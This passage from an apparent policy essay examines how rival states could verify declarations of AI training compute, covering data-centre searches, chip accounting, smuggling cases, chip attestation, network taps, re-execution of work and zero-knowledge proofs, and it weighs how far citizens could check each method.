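Power readings would be better at exposing false claims that chips stood idle. In the earlier example, a company logged 6.4 days of training on 10,000 H100s as idle time. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, its servers would have drawn about 10 MW throughout those days, which a citizen could see on a graph. The company's obvious defence would be that the chips were serving customers.

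Ordinary meters record too slowly to settle that dispute. According to Parshall, about 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. They tested this on simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm. Such a meter would be a special instrument at the site, and its readings would not be part of the public record.

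Grid data also exclude electricity that a site generates itself, such as the output of the gas turbines in Memphis. A utility's readings are independent evidence only if the declaring party does not control the utility, and a rival government may doubt that when the declaring party is a state.

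## Looking for data centres and chips that were not declared

A declaration can describe every listed site and training run correctly and still omit others. Its completeness is therefore the hardest claim to check, because confirming that every entry is accurate doesn't prove that nothing is missing, although a photograph of one unlisted data centre is enough to disprove it.

A short calculation shows how much a search that finds nothing is worth. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a hidden site. A search that would find such a site nine times out of ten comes back empty. The chance of a hidden site is now:

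(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = about 2 percent

If the search would find the site only half the time, the chance would still be 11 percent. A verifier can estimate the success rate by running the search on known sites and counting the misses. This estimate is probably too high, because most owners of known sites weren't trying to hide them.

### What the largest public list covers

Epoch AI does not need the owners' help to compile its database of 96 data centres, so the database gives some idea of how much an open search finds. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The compute outside the database could therefore be from about a quarter to more than twice the compute in it.

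Most of the missing compute is probably not hidden. The analysts prioritise large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. They sometimes find others by chance, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany. A government that controls its press and its companies could remove many of these leads, so the same methods might find much less in a country that wanted to hide data centres.

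### Searching by satellite and by electricity use

A verifier who doesn't want to depend on leads could examine satellite images of every building in a country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that such a survey would miss data centres smaller than about 10 MW, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate relies on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. In Clymer's test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

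Smaller sites are harder to spot because their cooling looks ordinary. The last column of this table shows how long H100s running in a 16-bit format at 40 percent utilisation would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 3 days |
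| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 290 days |

A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and cooling towers stand out on a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Because the country has millions of smaller buildings, 3 percent is still a large number, but few of them would have a row of towers.

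Inspectors could also search electricity records, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. The true number is probably higher, since the estimate misses some corporate and Chinese facilities. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also have a steady load of this size, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. Inspectors could probably check a list of that length. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW raises the count to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and inspectors could not pick out a steady load that small among the millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone.

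The two searches complement each other, because a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW around the clock deserves a visit. However, the utility would have to supply the electricity records, and a state might not allow it to.

The detection limit also determines which compute caps a survey can support. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A survey that reliably finds any larger site could help enforce a cap somewhat above that level, provided nobody combines several small sites, but it would be of little use for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

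All this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting can reveal that something is missing without anyone knowing where it is:

unexplained chips = chips acquired − chips exported − chips lost or retired − chips declared

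Suppose sellers' figures imply that a country has acquired 1,200,000 H100-equivalents. The country says it has exported 60,000, retired 90,000 and still has 1,030,000. That leaves 20,000 unexplained, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

But the sellers' figures may be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates totals from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With that much error, the country could have acquired between 800,000 and 1,800,000 chips. The unexplained stock would then be between −380,000 and 620,000. A negative number means that the country accounted for more chips than it acquired.

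A verifier can reasonably object only when the gap is larger than the error. If the true total really is 1,200,000, the country could hide 400,000 and its declaration would still fit the low end of the estimate. Better records reduce the amount it could hide:

| Possible error in the total | Stock that could go unnoticed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 400,000 | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
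| 10 percent | 120,000 | 6 hours | 24 days |
| 1 percent | 12,000 | 2.4 days | 8 months |
| 0.1 percent | 1,200 | 24 days | 6.6 years |

Today's public estimates belong in the first row. The last row would require something like a register of serial numbers from the manufacturers, and even that would not protect a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The other entries in the account also add errors. If the country retired only 60,000 chips rather than 90,000, it has 30,000 more to use, so an agreement would need proof that retired chips no longer work. Epoch AI's sales figures do not model retirements. An honest country can also appear to be missing chips. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, sellers may record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, and the finished servers can then take weeks or months to install.

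Simple bookkeeping errors can distort estimates of the world's compute. In April 2026, analysts found that they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "Other" owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). That is about as much compute as the whole Stargate campus in Abilene has.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data to set a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they take as the bound. This seems too low, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A company known to own a million chips could keep some of them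 at an undeclared site.

New chips are much easier to count than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could register each new chip before it left the supply chain. The number of chips made before registration began would remain uncertain, but this would matter less each year as those chips wore out.

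### An account for China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies this method to a real country. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, added up four sources of compute:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
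| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague independently made an estimate based on the needs of Chinese AI models and got nearly the same number. This is encouraging, but the agreement could be luck because both estimates have wide ranges.

If declarations list chips by location, the chips used remotely would belong on other countries' lists, leaving about 1.8 million in China. A reader's comment below the article quotes an official Chinese figure of 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2025. This equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers. In the 8-bit case, a verifier would want an explanation for the gap of about one million chips.

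### What the smuggling cases establish

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smuggling makes a count of each country's chips inaccurate because sellers' records place the smuggled chips in the wrong country. If a chip were sold to a company in Malaysia and then smuggled to China, it would seem to be missing from Malaysia's declaration, and China could leave it out of its own declaration without creating an obvious discrepancy.

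The firmest evidence is a guilty plea from October 2025, in which a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 of those chips as having reached China.

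In a much larger case that has not gone to trial, American prosecutors charged a broker and two managers at the server manufacturer Supermicro in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the managers' direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

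The prosecutors also allege that the group set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, and later used some of them to prepare for a government inspection. If so, an inspector who only counted servers and read their labels would have found nothing missing.

A third case resembles the worked account above. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did.

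Public allegations up to the end of 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but in December 2026 prosecutors updated the Supermicro indictment to allege that the defendants had also diverted servers for Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If some of the same servers appear in both cases, the total counts them twice.

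Epoch AI estimates total chip smuggling by assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of it is detected, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the authorities know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

A second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

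Some evidence of smuggling is open to anyone. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade data. These records can refute a claim that no restricted chips reached China, but the shipments are worth only about half a percent as much as the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

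Customs statistics come closer to the likely scale of smuggling. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A layperson can calculate the $3.2 billion gap, but deciding whether it reflects smuggling takes more expertise, because two customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently.

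### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A hidden data centre still needs builders, technicians and researchers who know about it. A whistleblower programme gives these people a protected way to report it. Suppose that 200 people know about a site and that each has, independently, a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^200 = about 87 percent

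The chance falls to 18 percent with only 20 people, or with 200 people if fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why whistleblowing works better for large sites and in countries where people can speak without much danger.

Interviews let a verifier choose whom to question, rather than wait for someone to come forward, and compare the answers of people who had no chance to agree on a story. But the state may have coached or threatened the staff, and an outsider reading a transcript can hardly judge whether a nervous engineer was lying.

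A tip is most useful to the public when it gives a location. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. An American research institute published commercial satellite images of the site that December, and international inspectors visited it in February 2003. People could look at the images instead of having to trust the opposition group, which had an interest in embarrassing the Iranian government.

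National intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants, but publishing what they learn may expose how they learned it. If they withhold the evidence, outsiders have to take their word for it. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Other governments could not question his informants, and American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

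A state has more reason to trust its own intelligence than anything its rival publishes. Secret evidence might therefore be enough to reassure the United States and China about each other, but a citizen of Brazil would have no way to check either government's conclusion.

### How three proposals combine the searches

Koopmanschap and Barten compared which methods eight proposals include. Three of them are the six-layer scheme by Baker and colleagues, the survey of mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart, and the 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues:

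| Method | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft or drones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Electricity use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews and human sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring where researchers work | No | Yes | Yes |
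| Intercepted communications and hacking | Yes | Yes | Not named |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three of them (chip features, network taps and sensors) work only on equipment the verifier already knows about. Their scheme relies mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to find hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart offer up to a hundred measures from which negotiators could choose.

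Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from the member states would run an organised search, combining mandatory reports, supply-chain records, open sources, electricity data and whistleblowers' tips with inspections of suspected sites. The treaty would also let the United States and China gather their own intelligence, though it does not single out intercepted communications. The ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities simplifies the search, because searchers have to find the chips but need not prove what the chips computed.

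Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a site, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But all three are less likely to expose a smaller site, because it has less cooling equipment, draws less power and employs fewer people.

This is a serious problem for the draft treaty, because the largest cluster it permits is 16 H100s, which fit into two standard servers, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000. Better chip accounts would not solve the problem, since 16 H100-equivalents are less than a millionth of the world stock of about 20 million. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would be more than sixty times the permitted size and could reach the treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in a month. Searchers would probably need an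 insider to find it.

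## What needs evidence from the hardware

Even if searchers found every data centre in a country and counted every chip, they would not know what the chips had computed. A verifier needs evidence from inside the building to check whether the listed chips did the declared work and no other.

This evidence has to take a form that protects the owner's secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size of a developer's compute resources among the claims that outsiders should be able to verify, but only if verification doesn't compromise the AI system's security or proprietary information. An inspector therefore cannot simply copy the training data and read the code.

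### Attestation by the chip

An attestation is a device's signed statement about the software it is running. During production, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key that should never leave the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, a small built-in program hashes the software about to run, and the chip signs the hash. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the software the owner declared.

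Some AI chips also offer "confidential computing", which keeps code and data in a protected area of the chip and provides evidence of which code is there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes today's features as a patchwork. It proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access.

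Attestation identifies a program, but the same training program could run for a day or a month. To support a FLOP figure, the chips would also have to keep a signed log of their activity. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately leave smaller margins of error than any other method. They also expect severe security problems, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

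The main difficulty is trusting the chip's maker. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. If China relied on H100 attestations to check an American declaration, it would have to believe that nobody at either company had kept copies of the signing keys or built in a way to sign false statements. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

Examining the chips would not prove that they are free of tampering. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the techniques for checking a chip's design and production, and concluded that no single one provides sufficient protection. An attacker could hide a function in a circuit design that the chip company buys from a supplier, alter the impurities that make a transistor work, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. No software update could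 repair such a chip.

### Network taps that commit to traffic

A verifier can instead record the data entering and leaving the building with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The German stock exchange already uses taps in its trading network, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a tap on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the data centre's owner keeps the traffic. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the owner has to produce data that give the same hash. The owner does this in a sealed facility, so the verifier never sees the data.

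Each hash is a commitment, but the verifier's tap produces it while the data are passing through the cable. It is better evidence than a log the company signs, because to mislead the verifier the company would have to send false traffic at the time it claims to have done the work.

The tap also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in the traffic. The owner could encode them in packet fields that can hold almost any number, or in the gaps between packets. The tap therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. If either side chose the random numbers, it could encode messages in them, so the two sides generate them together by commit-and-reveal, as in the court draw.

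A tap at the edge of the building shows what left it, not everything the chips did. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not directly prevent undeclared work, but makes it hard to get the results out unnoticed. Even then, an owner could hide information in the AI's answers to customers. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same question, and an owner could use these differences as a code. Statistical checks reduce the hidden information to about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is still:

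200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a secretly trained model of one terabyte could leave in under three days. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the chips are busy with customers and that the owner controls every answer.

Taps on the cables between chips would provide more direct evidence of training, because the chips use these cables to exchange the changes they make to the model. But the cables carry far more data than those at the building's edge, so the taps would probably record only random samples. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, and optical taps inside it about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge or about $20 million to $150 million inside. Many of the shortest links are copper. Tapping copper is much harder than tapping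 optical fibre and would require help from the companies that make the network equipment.

Limiting the speed of these links would be simpler than recording their traffic. Training needs faster links between chips than answering customers does, and experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this distinction. An owner could therefore connect small groups of chips by links too slow for efficient training. This would suit a site declared only for answering customers, but it would be less effective against training methods that combine results less often.

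The complete tap was still a design in June 2026. Its main parts are on sale, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Power sensors and memory tests

A sensor on a server's power cable is much simpler than an AI chip, and the verifier can supply the sensor. Baker and colleagues describe how it could help verify a declaration. The verifier first checks that the declared work is real by repeating some of it on a separate, guarded cluster. The verifier then calculates how much electricity the declared work should have used and compares this with the sensor's readings. If the servers used much more, they may also have done undeclared work.

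This comparison requires a good model of how efficiently each job could have run. If the verifier assumes 40 percent utilisation but the owner's engineers can reach 50 percent, they could do a quarter more computation in the same time without standing out. Baker and colleagues list this modelling as an open research problem, along with the design of sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The verifier also has to be sure that every power cable has a sensor.

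Readings other than power can help classify a chip's work. Hausenloy and Li used a large language model to estimate, from power, temperature, memory use and similar data, whether chips are training a model and how large that model is. But figures such as memory use normally come from the chip's own software, so a verifier who relies on them must trust the chip again.

A memory test could help check chips that the owner declares idle. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short deadline. If the owner has kept a secret model in that memory, some of the random data must be stored elsewhere and will take longer to fetch. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a verifier can measure this difference reliably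 over a data centre's network.

### Repeating part of the work

Re-execution can check the content of a record as well as its size. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used in each interval. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. This takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original run. But repeated training gave slightly different results each time, so the verifier had to accept approximate matches, and other researchers soon found ways to forge records within the permitted margin.

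Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to international agreements in 2023. In his proposal, each chip occasionally stores a hash of the model it is training. Inspectors examine a sample of chips, and the owner must present a training record that accounts for the stored hashes. The hashes tie the record to particular chips, which proof of learning did not do, but the verifier must trust those chips to log their own work.

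The approximate matches come from rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

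A verifier who knows the order in which numbers were added can also reproduce the rounding errors. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this for inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. Repeated runs on the same type of chip, with the same software and settings, gave results that were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some models with compressed parameters, where the software let parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finished.

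Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It correctly predicted every bit of a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters. A verifier could therefore check a rival's work on Nvidia chips without owning or trusting one. The chips' owner would have to disclose the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together. Only the batch size changes while the system is running.

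Rounding errors can reveal some undeclared work, because secretly adding requests to a batch can change the rounding in the declared ones. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size made no difference to the rounding when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The errors also never showed what the other requests contained. An owner could therefore hide some extra work next to long prompts, and a verifier would need another way to look for it.

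These results do not cover training, which is the subject of most compute declarations. Training involves many more kinds of software, and each step depends on all the previous ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method from 2024 that controls the hardware closely enough for an auditor to replay training. But Cankaya, in an online discussion, suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. For now, re-execution is better at testing an owner's claim that the chips were serving customers than at testing claims about training.

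### One request from tap to disclosure

That claim was the likely defence of the company that trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 8.7 days but logged 6.4 of those days as idle time.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that could test this. The working draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026, combines taps with re-execution. Say that one of the customers asked for a summary of a contract. The request would go through the system as follows:

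1. The request reaches a group of a few hundred chips through a tapped cable, and the summary leaves by the same cable. The tap sees both as part of a stream of bytes that also contains file transfers and other customers' requests.
2. The tap hashes the stream and sends out only the hashes. The company and the verifier both store them and note when they arrived. The company also calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
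3. The company keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier selects the hashes for this request at random. The challenge goes through a one-way link into a sealed room at the company's data centre.
5. The company supplies the original bytes, the manifest entry and the details needed for an exact repetition, such as the batch size.
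6. The room contains three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the company's side, one by the verifier's side and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the bytes against the hashes and runs the model again on the contract.
7. If the three clusters agree, the room releases a short result. When there is no problem, this could be just the list of hashes that the verifier challenged.

The check can also end early. If the company cannot produce bytes that match the hashes, it has failed the check. If the repeated summary differs from the recorded one, the company may have lied about the details, or there may be a technical fault. If the three clusters produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

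A company that had spent the 6.4 days training would have too little customer traffic to present. It could try to hide this by serving customers on a tenth of its chips and training on the rest. Every request the verifier selected would then pass, because each one was real, and the verifier could detect the deception only by comparing total traffic with the chips' capacity. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 10,000 chips could produce 20 million tokens per second, so traffic of 2 million tokens per second would leave nine-tenths of their capacity unexplained. Cankaya calls this comparison "resource accounting" and refers to unpublished work on it.

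The company might also move data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers blocking every such signal unrealistic and aims to keep hidden communication below about a thousand bits per second. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take more than 250 years.

Applying the system to training would require taps on much busier cables or a single sealed perimeter around the whole cluster. A reader of the draft pointed out that a run across several data centres would be harder still. Cankaya replied that a verifier could take random samples from the links between sites, but that larger data centres will probably make such runs unnecessary. That prediction seems optimistic, since developers already train across sites.

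Cankaya designed the system for more ambitious rules than a compute cap, such as a ban on certain uses of AI. To enforce them, the sealed room would also run AI inspectors that judge what each request was for. Readers objected that the inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could hide real violations among them. A compute declaration largely avoids this problem, because the verifier only has to establish how much work the chips did and whether it was training.

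### Why no chip has to satisfy both sides

In the draft, neither side relies on a chip that the other controls. Cankaya advises researchers not to spend time on a processor that two rival states could both trust. In nuclear arms control, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

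The system instead lets each side watch the other's devices through parts that contain no electronics. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. An inspector can see under a microscope that it has no circuits. When the verifier's tap sends a hash, a splitter gives the company an identical copy. The company does not need to know how the tap works, because it can see everything the tap sends.

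The verifier's device might still hide a signal in the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the company's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back again before it leaves. The verifier may suspect the company of altering the hashes during this conversion, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device for comparison.

Another problem is that repeating the work requires fast AI chips, and both sides may lack chips they fully trust. In the draft, a small, simple computer sends the inputs to a fast chip, but not the company's claimed answer, and then compares the chip's result with that answer. Because a compromised chip does not have the claimed answer, it can produce a match only by doing the calculation correctly.

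A tap can still miss an undeclared cable, and an intruder could replace the tap with a copy. Both sides therefore need guards and inspectors at the building, and the draft treats this as a precondition. It also assumes that the verifier knows about every data centre, and leaves the search for hidden ones to other methods.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without seeing the private data that went into it. The owner runs a program that turns the computation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that some secret values satisfy them all. Anyone with the right software can check the proof, and an owner who had done the computation wrongly would have practically no chance of passing.

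For a training run, the company would first commit to the training data and the starting model. It could then prove, without revealing the data, that the declared procedure turns them into the finished model. Since the proof would cover every step, a reader could calculate the run's FLOP from the number of steps and the size of the model.

The obstacle is the cost of producing such proofs. Liang and colleagues compare the published systems:

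| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image model with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image model with 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result of the finished model | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result of the finished model | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

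At Kaizen's speed, proving a 100,000-step training run would take 2.8 years for a model thousands of times smaller than today's large language models.

Proofs for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, are closer to practical use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of about 17 seconds per step for a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. Checking the combined proof for all of them took 0.13 seconds on a laptop, so almost anyone could do it.

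Liang and colleagues examine only the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove each step. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. Liang and colleagues calculated their proving times by measuring the main operations separately, with artificial data, and adding the results.

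Even so, the overhead is large. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP to process the 512 tokens in the test. The Nvidia A100 used in the test could do that in about 0.11 seconds at 40 percent utilisation, so producing the proof takes roughly 1,200 times as long as the computation. If training had the same overhead, proving the 8.7-day run would occupy its chips for almost 29 years.

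More importantly, this kind of proof doesn't show how much compute the developer used in training. A developer could train a model with ten times the declared compute, commit to that model, and truthfully prove its test results.

Owners could also use zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of customer requests. An older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a useful sample even from a data centre with 200,000 chips. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they would not reproduce the chips' exact rounding errors. Including those errors in a proof is an unsolved problem.

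Even if proofs become much faster, they will cover only the computations that the owner chooses to prove. A perfect proof of one training run does not show that the chips did nothing else that month. The verifier would still need taps or sensors to check for other work.

### What a citizen could check

An agreement could require the parties to publish signatures, hashes and proofs. If it did, the four questions would have these answers:

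| | Public inputs? | Possible for a layperson? | Settles the claim? | Shows who is at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes | With a program | Only if the chip and its maker are honest, and only for the software it ran | No: a bad signature could mean fraud or a defect |
| Network tap | The hashes, but not the traffic | No | Only for what crossed the tapped cables | Usually, if the owner cannot produce matching data |
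| Power sensors | The readings | Reading a graph, but not judging it | No: other work can use the same power | No |
| Re-execution | No | No | For the sampled work, if the record is genuine | Not always: a mismatch could be a technical fault |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes | With a program | For the proven run, but not for other work | Yes: an owner who cannot give a valid proof has not met the requirement |

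Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs look best in the first two columns. Citizens could choose who writes their checking program, just as they could for the hashes in a court draw. But a valid signature proves only that someone used a certain key. It cannot show that the key is inside a genuine device, that the device is on the right cable, or that there isn't a second cable with no device on it.

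Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to accept similar assurances for voting machines. An attestation improves on the checksum that the Nedap machines displayed, because a program on another computer can check its signature, but the hash in the attestation still comes from the device being checked. Citizens can't solve this by delegating the check to an expert, who could examine the signature but could not enter the data centre to inspect the wiring.

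The Nedap machines had a single supplier and a single official tester, while the system in Cankaya's draft uses devices from rivals. To pass off a false result, a cheat would have to make the verifier's and the third party's clusters agree with its own, so one uncompromised device is enough to block it. As in the court draw, people with opposed interests watch one another. This greatly reduces the trust required, provided that the devices are independent. Rival governments might still buy components from the same few chipmakers, and one hidden flaw could then affect all three clusters.

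The participants again get the strongest guarantee, because each can trust the cluster it built. A Brazilian citizen has to trust that the two governments are not covering for each other, which they might do if both wanted to exceed a compute cap. If a Brazilian university supplied the third cluster, Brazilians would have someone on site with no stake in either country's AI industry, but they would still have to take that person's word for what was there.

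## What needs inspectors, and how much of their work can be published

Signatures and network taps cannot rule out a chip in the wrong building or a cable that bypasses the taps, so someone has to go inside the data centre.

### What a person on site can establish

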